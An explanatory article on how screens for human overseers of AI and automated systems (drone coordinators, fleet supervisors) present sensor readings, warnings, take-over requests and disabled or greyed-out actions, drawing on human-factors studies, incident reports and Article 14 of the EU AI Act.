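# What a human overseer of an AI system is shown: greyed-out options, action sets, sensor readings and permission requests

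## What human overseers do and what they need from a screen

A human overseer is a person assigned to watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong or looks likely to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers mostly know the system through a screen, so what the screen shows and which actions it offers largely determine what they can know and do.

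In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for drones, such as those making deliveries, that fly beyond the sight of the people responsible for them. "Flight coordinators" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe, and they would not need an FAA pilot's certificate, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. They would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which reports that industry groups have objected that such simplified interfaces effectively rule out traditional control by a pilot. The US government's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

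Suppose that one of these drones is hovering over a garden and its software cannot confirm that the landing spot is clear. The coordinator's screen might hold the following parts:

- Sensor readings, which are displayed values that stand for some state of the drone or its surroundings, such as battery charge or wind speed.
- Warnings, which draw attention to a reading or a fault. A take-over request is a warning that the automated system needs a human to decide or take control.
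- The action set, meaning the actions the coordinator may choose from at that moment, such as holding position, trying another spot or flying back. An open action is one that the coordinator can see and select. A greyed-out action stays visible, but the coordinator cannot select it.
- A recommendation, if the software marks one action as the best.
- An action trace, which is the displayed record of the steps a system took, with its stated reasons and the results. Traces matter most with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer.

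### Approving an action and watching a running system

Some systems propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of warehouse software that reorders products. A human must be able to review an order and change its quantity or timing before it goes out. When a software agent prompts a person to allow or deny an action, the prompt is called a permission request.

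Other systems run by themselves while the overseer watches and corrects. Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the manoeuvre until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can temporarily take the wheel or change one setting just this once, such as the distance at which the car reverses direction. The automation resumes afterwards in each case, which distinguishes an intervention, in Herrmann's sense, from an emergency stop.

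If the overseer does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, but a running system continues, so an overseer who misses a warning lets the next step happen without deciding to. An overseer who approves actions therefore needs a good description of the one proposed, while an overseer who watches a running system needs a screen that catches their attention in time and then clearly shows the available actions. Herrmann says an interface for intervention should let people observe the automated process selectively, present or even suggest the possible steps, and provide controls that start and end an intervention quickly and sometimes reverse it.

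Herrmann also wants intervention to stay rare, arguing that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system that needs constant correction. But manual skill deteriorates without use, as Bainbridge (1983) described for operators of industrial processes. An experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. The FAA's flight coordinators would avoid part of this problem because they would never steer by hand. They would still need to be able to diagnose faults, a skill Bainbridge lists separately, and they would depend entirely on the commands the screen offers.

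### Knowing enough and being able to change the outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective if and only if they know enough about the situation (epistemic access), can make a relevant difference to it (causal power), are in control of their own conduct, and intend to do the job properly. The first two conditions depend heavily on the screen's design, but a tired or unwilling overseer fails on the last two whatever the screen looks like.

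Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. The drone coordinator would have to understand what the drone is doing, what could go wrong, which commands exist, what each would lead to and which result is preferable. This knowledge only has to be good enough to avert the harm.

Gaube and colleagues divide the process of gaining this knowledge into stages, which helps to locate a failure. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a coordinator may fail to learn of a gust because the wind speed is in a corner of a crowded display. A larger font would help with that, but not if the drone had no wind sensor or the coordinator lacked the training to know what 12 metres per second means.

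Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. How much of it an overseer needs depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot working beside a person may need a stop button or manual control, whereas for software that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the result and report the problem. They distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a decision that nobody in the workplace acts on. A button that halts a production line is a real option even when pressing it would be foolish. An override gives little power if it is available for only a split second and the overseer cannot use it that fast.

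The action set affects both conditions. Greying out an action removes some of the overseer's causal power and can also change what the overseer believes. A coordinator who finds "land here" greyed out may draw a conclusion, possibly a wrong one, about the ground below or the remaining actions.

All of this is conceptual work, and Sterz and colleagues say that linking particular design features to the four conditions will in some cases take considerable empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some early evidence on what overseers want. It describes four design workshops with experts in psychology and computer science, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.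 Afterwards, the participants asked for a clear understanding of their task and responsibilities, insight into how the AI system reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution of their own, and exchange with colleagues and with the system. These are the stated wishes of a small group from two fields, and the workshops did not measure whether a screen built to meet them would help anyone catch more errors.

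### How many options the computer leaves

The idea that software can take over part of a choice is much older than current AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators. They proposed a scale of automation levels, in contrast to the common view that a system is either automated or not. In the version textbooks now usually print, three of the lower levels concern options: the computer offers a complete set of actions, narrows the set to a few, or suggests one.

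If a drone has eight possible commands, its screen could show all eight as open, leave three open, or highlight "fly back". The human makes the final choice in every case, but the software's mistakes have different consequences. When all eight are open, the overseer can still pick the right command even if the software has misjudged the situation. If the software has removed the right command, the overseer cannot pick it unless the screen offers a way to reopen it. A suggestion ranks higher on the scale than a short list, yet it may restrict the overseer less, because the other seven commands can stay open. The scale is therefore a poor guide for choosing between the two designs. Critics complained early on that it gave designers no guidance, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

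### Why a usable screen can still mislead

Narrowing and suggesting both affect perceived plausibility, which is how likely the overseer thinks an action is to resolve the situation. This belief can differ from the action's real chance of success. It is easy to confuse a correct belief with two properties of the screen, transparency and usability. Transparency is how much the screen reveals about what the system is doing, on what grounds and with what certainty. Usability is how easily an overseer can read the screen and carry out a chosen action.

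Neither property guarantees a good decision. If a faulty sensor leads the drone's software to grey out the only safe command, the coordinator may still see three large, clearly labelled buttons, press one within two seconds and find the screen pleasant to use. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or filter when it is wrong. A less tidy screen that made the coordinator hesitate might work better in this case, but it would work worse on the many days when the filter is right.

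Over-reliance is a behaviour. Herrmann, drawing on earlier work about trust, uses "over-trust" for the related attitude, which is trust that exceeds the system's reliability, and "under-trust" for trust that falls short of it. Under-trust is also a problem, because the overseer spends effort on unnecessary checks. A good screen would bring trust into line with reliability, which is harder than raising trust.

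Oversight is more difficult when the system performs well. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long period without bad consequences can make them careless. They also describe an anchoring effect: a judge who first sees a high computed risk of reoffending becomes more likely to judge the risk high, and pays more attention to information that supports that judgment. In their survey of earlier research, Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. They also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

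### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and from when

European law turns some of these ideas into duties. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current wording of the provision on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues matched a 2024 text of that list to their own conditions:

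| Point in Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
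| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely through a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power, self-control |

The list is uneven, as Sterz and colleagues complain. The stop button is the only control it names. The rest is general, with no details on which other actions a screen must offer or how a disabled action should look. A screen that greyed out its only means of stopping the system would be hard to reconcile with point (e). Whether software may grey out other actions is a case-by-case judgement. It seems natural to treat a filtered action set as an output that people may over-rely on, but this is not explicit in the article.

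The European Commission's *Article 26* text separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. An overseer without that authority could not intervene, even with a well-designed screen.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from their general start date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that decides on university admissions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU's product-safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act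 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and one lawfully marketed unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling a system with an old screen if it leaves the design unchanged. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to the delivery drone. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes civil aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including the factory robot, to a similar arrangement. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

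## How sensor readings and warnings are displayed

The coordinator of a delivery drone cannot feel the wind around it, but sees a wind reading on a screen. Several steps have to go right for the coordinator to form a correct belief about the wind from that reading.

### From the physical state to the overseer's belief

Suppose that gusts around the drone reach 14 metres per second. A sensor measures the airflow, but it may have frozen, or the drone's frame may shelter it. Software then processes the signal. If it averages over ten seconds, the result will be lower than the gusts, and if the radio link drops, it may keep passing on the last value it received. The display turns the result into a number, an icon or a colour, perhaps green for anything below 10. If the value is frozen, a larger icon makes it more convincing without correcting it. Finally, the coordinator has to look at the reading,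 understand it and draw a conclusion, such as that the drone can hold its position.

A reading can also mean something different from what the overseer thinks it means. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but stuck open instead of closing when the pressure fell. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. Although alarms rang and warning lights flashed, the operators did not realise that cooling water was pouring out of the valve as steam.

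According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the valve had stuck open in an incident a year earlier, and the plant had then added an indicator light to the control room. The light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission found that this contributed to the confusion.

The light's circuit could show only the command sent to the valve. The command matches the valve's position whenever the equipment works, so an operator could have watched such a light for years without finding a reason to doubt it. The two differ only when the valve fails, which is when the operator most needs to know its position. A drone screen would have the same flaw if it showed "package released" as soon as the software sent the release command. It could instead show "release command sent" and add a separate reading from a sensor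 on the hook. If there is no such sensor, the screen should show the hook's state as unknown.

The last step, in which the overseer forms a belief from the display, is harder to inspect. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but there was no crash.

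The car had reacted correctly until the worker's wrong answer set it moving. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the error could have come from the picture the worker saw, its timing or how the worker read it. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the worker replied, which might have suggested that the bus's signals were off. A month earlier, Waymo had notified the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is now investigating whether that recall worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

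### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Researchers usually call the belief an overseer needs "situation awareness". The standard definition, which *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* quotes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, is perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes this three-level model as the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare.

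For the drone coordinator, perceiving means noticing that the battery is at 18% and the wind at 12 metres per second. Understanding means realising that the drone is using more power than usual because it is working against the wind. Projecting means seeing that it will not get home if it hovers for another two minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island perceived many alarms but failed to understand them, partly because the valve light supported a different explanation.

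Failures to perceive are nevertheless common. *Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on displays for smart vehicles, attributes about 76% of situation-awareness errors in aviation to them. The typical causes are omission, distraction, narrowed attention and high workload. The share seems to be lower in medicine. *A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* cites an analysis of 200 critical incidents in anaesthesia and critical care, in which 38% involved errors of perception, 31.5% errors of comprehension and 12% errors of projection. Perception accounts for just under half of these awareness errors. Different people classified the two sets of cases, so the gap between the fields may be smaller than it looks.

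Much of display design tries to make readings easier to notice, because a designer can make them brighter or louder. Testing is needed to determine whether this also improves the overseer's decisions.

### The simulated drone task

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the participant plays the controller of a simulated drone and sees its camera picture with ten icons in the margins. Five icons show the distance to the remote control, the distance to the next obstacle, the altitude, the drone's speed and the wind speed. The other five show the battery level, the weather, and whether the propeller works, the camera works and the drone can land where it is. Each icon represents one kind of information, such as a mountain with an upward arrow for altitude, and the current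 value appears below it.

A round runs as follows:

1. The drone flies by itself along a fixed path for 20 to 30 seconds.
2. It gets into a critical situation, and a beep starts the take-over request. The video continues for ten seconds, during which the participant can study the icons and the camera picture.
3. The video ends and six actions appear: go up, go down, go left, go right and two ways of landing, such as "land immediately" and "land under shelter".
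4. The participant has seven seconds to click one of them, while a counter runs down in the corner.

The warning and the choice are separate because of earlier research on self-driving cars. In one study, drivers who had five seconds to take over reacted faster than drivers who had seven, but drove worse. In another, drivers were slower to grab the wheel when an explanation came at the same time as the request to take over. Gundappa and colleagues therefore put all the information into the first ten seconds and left the last seven for the decision.

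Each of the 20 scenarios combines two kinds of problem, such as a damaged propeller and a tree, or snow and a low battery. The problems came from a questionnaire that ten drone users answered. In one scenario, the drone becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude while the camera shows a mountain ahead. The right answer is to go down, out of the wind, but someone who looks only at the picture may choose to go up, over the mountain.

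Participants needed no knowledge of drones, because the instructions contained the necessary rules. Wind is stronger higher up, and fog is thicker near the ground. Rain and snow damage the drone. A drone with a broken propeller or camera flies less precisely, so obstacles become more dangerous and landing may require more open space. The instructions also warned that "land immediately" was right only if the landing icon showed that landing was possible, and that the named landing spots might be unsuitable.

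Every scenario had at least one correct and one incorrect action. The researchers tested the scenarios beforehand and made them harder where nearly everyone succeeded, so the error rates do not estimate how often real drone controllers make mistakes. The task also measures only the decision, since participants did not have to carry out a landing.

### Beeps, highlighted icons and speech

Gundappa and colleagues recruited 400 native English speakers online and assigned 80 to each of five designs of the take-over request. Each person saw ten scenarios. The designs were:

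- Beeps only. One beep opened the ten seconds and another closed them.
- A beep and highlighting, in which the icons relevant to the problem turned yellow.
- A beep, highlighting and a spoken sentence, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."
- A beep, highlighting and spoken fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!"
- A beep, a spoken sentence and synchronised highlighting, in which each icon turned yellow only when the voice mentioned it.

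Every design showed all ten icons, so people who heard only beeps could still find the wind speed. The designs differed in how strongly they drew attention to it.

Over all 20 scenarios, participants chose a correct action in 48.7% of cases with beeps only, 51.3% with highlighting and 57.3% with highlighting and a spoken sentence. Gundappa and colleagues then looked at the scenarios one by one and removed seven. In five of these, people noticed the problem but typically reacted wrongly, and in the other two the landing options were unclear. The gaps were wider in the remaining 13:

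| Design | All 20 scenarios | 13 scenarios | Implied for the 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.74% | 48.74% | 48.7% |
| Highlighting | 51.32% | 56.86% | about 41% |
| Highlighting and spoken sentence | 57.32% | 67.63% | about 38% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that every scenario counts equally. Its baseline may be wrong, because the paper prints the same baseline, to two decimal places, for the full set and for the subset, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. If the true baseline for the 13 scenarios was higher, the benefit of speech in them was smaller than the 19 percentage points the table suggests. The last column still shows that people with highlighting did much worse in the removed scenarios than in the others, since that comparison does not use the baseline.

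The paper's significance tests cover only the 13 scenarios. In those, the spoken sentence with highlighting beat both the beeps (z = 2.95) and highlighting alone (z = 2.71), with p below 0.01 for both. Choosing the subset after seeing the results weakens this evidence, although the reason was sensible. The researchers wanted to know whether a message gets across, and in the seven removed scenarios a person could receive the message and still choose wrongly. But the full set matters more to someone designing a screen for real overseers, because a wrong choice crashes the drone whether or not the person received the message. The gain from speech across the full set was under nine points.

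Speech may add to a yellow icon because people can hear it while looking elsewhere. It may also help them understand the reading, since the voice calls the altitude "very high", whereas an icon with "39 m" below it leaves the participant to judge whether that is high. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group heard speech without highlighting.

Varying the spoken message brought no improvement. Fragments took about two seconds to say and the sentence about three, but people decided no faster with fragments and were somewhat less accurate (p = 0.068). They were also slightly less accurate and slower with synchronised highlighting, though neither difference was significant. The highlighting may have hurt because it held back information that the software already had. Time pressure explains few of the errors, since people took around three seconds to choose in every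 design and ran out of time in only about 3% of trials.

After each scenario, participants rated how well they had recognised the critical situation and how obvious the solution was. Those who heard the spoken sentence felt more certain that they had recognised the situation than those who heard only beeps, but they did not find the solution significantly more obvious. Several asked for a hint about what to do.

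### What a highlight implies about the readings left plain

In all five scenarios in which people reacted wrongly, the drone's propeller or camera was damaged, there was an obstacle in its path, and it could not land where it was. The landing icon showed that it could not land, but the software highlighted only the readings that had caused the take-over request, so it did not highlight the icon and the voice did not mention it. Many participants noticed the damage and chose to land.

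The software highlighted in yellow only the readings that had triggered the request, so a plain icon could still show a problem. Nobody had explained this to the participants, although the instructions had told them to check the landing icon. They probably thought that a drone with a broken propeller should land, and assumed that the software would have highlighted any reason not to.

Highlighting might have caused these errors in two ways. It may have drawn people's eyes away from the landing icon, or it may have made more of them notice the damage, after which landing seemed the natural response. In the second case, the highlight worked but the participants lacked training, which Gundappa and colleagues also mention. None of the five designs highlighted the landing icon, but testing one that did would help distinguish these explanations, especially with eye tracking.

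Research on visual search makes the first explanation plausible. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reviews studies in which a cue marks the wrong place. People often miss the real target in such cases, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. The effect is stronger in difficult tasks, where correct cues also help most. When researchers marked possible tumours on medical images with full circles, people found more tumours inside the marked area and fewer outside it than with dashed circles or a pair of bars.

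A gentler cue may therefore be safer than a hard boundary. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) tested graded highlighting, in which items can be highlighted to different degrees rather than only marked or unmarked. In one experiment, people searched grids of 100 items that contained zero, one or two targets. Graded highlights helped them, but random highlights seemed to be worse than none.

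These studies concern misplaced cues. The drone's highlights correctly marked the broken propeller, but they were incomplete. An overseer will not discover an omission by checking whether a highlighted reading is true.

Gundappa and colleagues suggest highlighting the icons that matter for the next action as well as those that explain the problem. In the five scenarios, both the propeller and landing icons would have been yellow. Two colours might be better, one for what is wrong and one for what limits the response, because an overseer could otherwise read a yellow landing icon as a suggestion to land. The designer could also put the warning on the "land immediately" button or grey the button out, though greying it out raises the separate question of what overseers infer about the other actions when one is disabled. But if six of ten icons are yellow, overseers can no longer tell from the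 colour where to look first.

### Watching several vehicles

An overseer can in principle read one drone's ten icons in ten seconds, but ten drones would have a hundred icons. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studies how awareness changes as a fleet grows. The system shows a miniature 3D model of the area in a headset, with small drones moving around the buildings they inspect, next to a flat map and a status board. Six experienced pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones.

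The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the interface and asked questions on all three levels of awareness. For the state of the drones, the perception question was how many had stopped working automatically, for example because they had lost GPS. The comprehension question was why each had stopped, and the projection question was how many more were likely to stop within the next minute. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale:

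| Drones | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting | Average | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 5.83 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 6.33 |

Most of the loss came between 5 and 10 drones. Awareness of the mission's overall progress fell less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.70. One pilot explained that with few drones there was time to improve the plan, while with many the priority was to keep everyone safe. Pilots of large fleets tended to leave the drones alone until an alert came, so they depended on the alerts and could miss anything the alerts left out.

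Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and their scores varied widely. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, which made the questions harder. Total coverage still rose from about 200 of the 532 inspection points with 5 drones to roughly 480 with 15, although coverage per drone fell from about 40 points to 32. An operator who considered only output would choose the largest fleet.

Alerts for people overseeing many vehicles have to get their attention without adding to the clutter. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tried to do this by warning only people who had missed an event. Twenty-five military students commanded a simulated mission in which three drones scouted ahead of a convoy. They watched three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table, and the experimenters twice called them away to do something else. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main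 map. If a participant did not look at a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

Participants performed significantly better with these cues than without them, and 88% did not notice the cues, so they may be less annoying to overseers than alarms. However, the comparison condition had no cues at all, so the same messages might have helped as much if everyone had received them every time, without an eye tracker. Participants who looked at the critical areas longer and more often also performed worse, so gaze is an imperfect sign of understanding.

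One way to limit interruptions is to intensify warnings in stages. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a screen with a bar for a "vigilance" score that the software calculates. The bar turns yellow at half the alarm threshold and red at the threshold, when a single chime sounds. If the score stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash. The overseer can move the threshold with a slider. The slider helps reduce needless alarms, but red can then indicate different conditions on different days, and a colleague who takes over the shift has to know where the slider is set. The paper presents the design as a way to prevent alert fatigue, but this has yet to be tested with overseers.

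Warnings can also be given by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibration motors on 18 people. Participants monitored a self-driving car or a drone while up to three other vehicles approached it, then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. The position of a vibration on the back indicated a vehicle's horizontal direction. For drones, an additional vibration on the upper chest meant the hazard was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. Each participant did the task with screens only, with the vest only and with both.

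Participants then rated their own awareness. The score is their understanding of the situation plus the attention they had available, minus the attention the situation demanded. When they monitored the drone, it averaged 16.0 with screens only, 21.5 with the vest only and 21.5 with both. For the car, the paper's table gives averages of 21.3 with screens only, 23.7 with the vest only and 25.5 with both. The paper's text instead gives 23.7 for the vest and screens together, apparently by mistake. Workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but the study had too little statistical power to rule out a modest increase.

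People who had only the vest and could see nothing thus felt more aware than people with three monitors. The vest signalled the direction of each hazard, whereas people with only screens had to find it in four camera feeds. An arrow on the screen might have had a similar effect, so the result does not show that touch is better than sight. Self-ratings are also a weaker measure than the questions Xu and colleagues asked. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which such ratings tracked confidence more closely than knowledge. In one respect the ratings favoured using both, since participants felt they understood the situation better with vest and screens than with either alone. An overseer who feels only a vibration can tell where something is but cannot check what it is.

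### Showing how uncertain a reading is

A reading of 12 metres per second might mean anything from 11 to 13, or from 6 to 18. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that when a forecast gives no range, readers often assume some uncertainty of their own. The amount they assume varies from person to person and may not fit the evidence.

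Their own three experiments had 923 participants, who played grid operators in an area with high wildfire risk. A chart showed wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, with a band around the forecast line. They had to decide whether to switch off an electrical circuit before the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. A correct decision earned 5 cents. Switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on when the wind crossed the limit cost 10 cents.

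These payments determine how much risk a participant should accept. If p is the probability that the wind crosses the limit, leaving the circuit on yields on average 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p cents, and switching it off yields 5p − 2 cents. The two are equal at p = 0.35, so a participant should switch off at a risk of 50% and leave the circuit on at 25%, even though the wind will then sometimes cross the limit. A single forecast line does not show this probability. At a risk of 40%, the middle of the forecast is still below the limit, but switching off is the better choice.

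Bands of different widths can correctly describe the same forecast, but the width a designer picks also influences how cautious the overseer will be. The experiments used a band that contains the middle 50% of the forecasts, so 25% lie above it. When the top of this band touches the limit, the risk is 25%, and someone who switches off only when the band crosses the limit will make good decisions without calculating anything. A 95% band has only 2.5% of the forecasts above it, so the same habit would lead people to switch off at a tiny risk. Earlier studies with a similar task found more cautious decisions with 95% bands.

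Some uncertainty has no number, as when a forecaster knows that the model handles valleys badly. Fygenson and colleagues added a label for the forecaster's confidence, such as low or high, and found that it changed people's decisions even though the band stayed the same. Several visual versions using colour, transparency or blur had similar effects to text. People therefore use such information, but the study does not establish that they decide better with it, because the outcomes that determined the payments followed the probabilities in the chart. In real operations, a low-confidence label would often be a good reason for more caution.

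Uncertainty marks also take up space and attention. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) compared ways of marking possible targets in augmented reality, where graphics overlay the user's view of the world. Percentages and marker size conveyed uncertainty best and scored well on preference and errors. But the marks that showed uncertainty most clearly also made the target harder to see, and some participants preferred colour for that reason. One called the percentages "easy to understand but distracting". Icons on a drone screen obscure the camera picture in the same way. The screen could show a range only for readings close to a limit, but overseers would then need to know that readings without a range are also inexact.

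## Ways to disable an action: hiding, greying out, warning and overriding

In the simulated drone task, participants could click "land immediately" even when the landing icon showed that the drone could not land, and many did. A designer could discourage or block that click in several ways. These differ in what the overseer learns about the problem and in what the overseer can still do if the software is wrong.

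### Five designs for the same command

Suppose a delivery drone's camera software detects an object on a lawn and classifies "land here" as unsafe. The screen could treat the command in any of these ways:

| Design | What the coordinator learns | Options if the software is wrong | Typical costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing, unless they remember the command | None on the screen | Searching for the command or forgetting it exists |
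| Grey it out | The command exists but is unavailable now | None on the screen, but they know what to ask for | Guessing at the reason, clicking in vain |
| Grey it out with a reason | Also why it is unavailable | They can spot the mistake, and fix its cause if the screen allows that | Time to read the reason |
| Leave it open with a warning | There is a risk, and the choice is theirs | Land at once | Ignoring correct warnings |
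| Block it until they give a reason | There is a risk, and exceptions exist | Land after a delay | Delay in every justified case, careless or false reasons |

Removing an option is the most reliable way to stop an action. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* covers three studies in which hospitals removed the option to order certain tests from their software. Laboratory tests and spending fell in all three. These drops were almost inevitable, and they don't show how many patients went without a test they needed.

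People can also wrongly conclude that a hidden option doesn't exist. Early versions of Microsoft Office hid rarely used menu items, and many users assumed that the software lacked those features, according to the usability specialist Nielsen in *Inactive GUI Controls*. Microsoft later went back to showing every item.

A greyed-out control avoids that error but is not self-explanatory. In the Baymard Institute's user tests of online shops, people often clicked a disabled drop-down menu several times, sometimes four, before concluding that it would not open. The delay matters little to a shopper, but a drone coordinator may have only a few seconds.

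A warning restricts the overseer least, and people often ignore it. Clinicians in some hospital systems override more than 90% of medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit.

Requiring a reason for each override may not reduce overrides much. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of allergy alerts in hospitals. In 13 of the 14 systems reviewed, prescribers could override an alert if they entered a reason, and the override rate was 97%. Adverse events followed between 0% and 6% of overrides, so prescribers were probably right to override many of the alerts.

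Whether a block is better than a warning depends on how often the software is right when the overseer wants to go ahead. Suppose that coordinators want to land 100 times on spots classified as unsafe, and that the software is right 95 times. If they ignore nine in ten warnings, whether correct or false, replacing the warning with a block prevents about 86 dangerous landings and loses four or five good ones. The block is then better unless losing a good landing is more than 19 times as bad as making a dangerous one. If the software is right only half the time, the block prevents as many good landings as dangerous ones. The case for a warning is stronger if coordinators can tell correct warnings from false ones.

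The software's overall accuracy can be misleading here. Trained coordinators will not try to land on a spot that is obviously blocked, so the software is likely to be wrong more often when they still want to land.

### What grey can mean

A plain grey "land here" button could have at least four meanings, and each calls for a different response:

- Landing is impossible, for example because the battery cannot get the drone to the spot. The coordinator should choose another command.
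- Landing is forbidden because the garden lies in a restricted zone. The coordinator should leave or ask someone who has the authority to grant an exception.
- Landing is unsafe because the camera has detected an object. The coordinator should look at the picture and, if the object is only a shadow, override the block.
- Landing is possible and safe, but the software ranks another spot higher. The coordinator can weigh that ranking against their own knowledge, and a recommendation would have done the job without disabling anything.

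A coordinator who mistakes one meaning for another can overestimate or underestimate the restriction. One who thinks an unsafe landing is impossible will not check whether the camera was wrong, and one who thinks a forbidden landing is merely not recommended may look for a way around the rule.

"Unsafe" is ambiguous, since the software may have detected an object or may have no clear view of the ground. A closer look at the picture helps if it detected an object, but the coordinator needs a better picture if the view is unclear. Herrmann similarly says that the driver of the self-parking car near the tree should know whether its sensors cannot register the problem or its software is misinterpreting the data. "Object detected by the lower camera" is therefore a much better label than "unavailable", and "lower camera blocked" would lead the coordinator to respond differently.

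### What interface guidelines recommend

Guidelines for ordinary software mostly recommend disabling a command that is temporarily unavailable and hiding one that is irrelevant. Smashing Magazine's *Hidden vs. Disabled In UX* (2024) advises designers to disable a feature if users should know it exists, and to explain why it is unavailable and how to re-enable it. The Cloudscape Design System gives the example of a delete button that stays disabled until the user selects something to delete. The elementary OS guideline *Avoid Widgets That Do Nothing* suggests hiding multi-display settings on a computer with only one display.

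There is more disagreement about permissions and lists. HashiCorp's *Disabled patterns* recommends hiding actions the user lacks permission to take, without an explanation, because people do not need them for their daily work. Staffbase's *Disabling elements* suggests filtering invalid options out of a list, because greyed-out ones make people wonder whether they are missing something.

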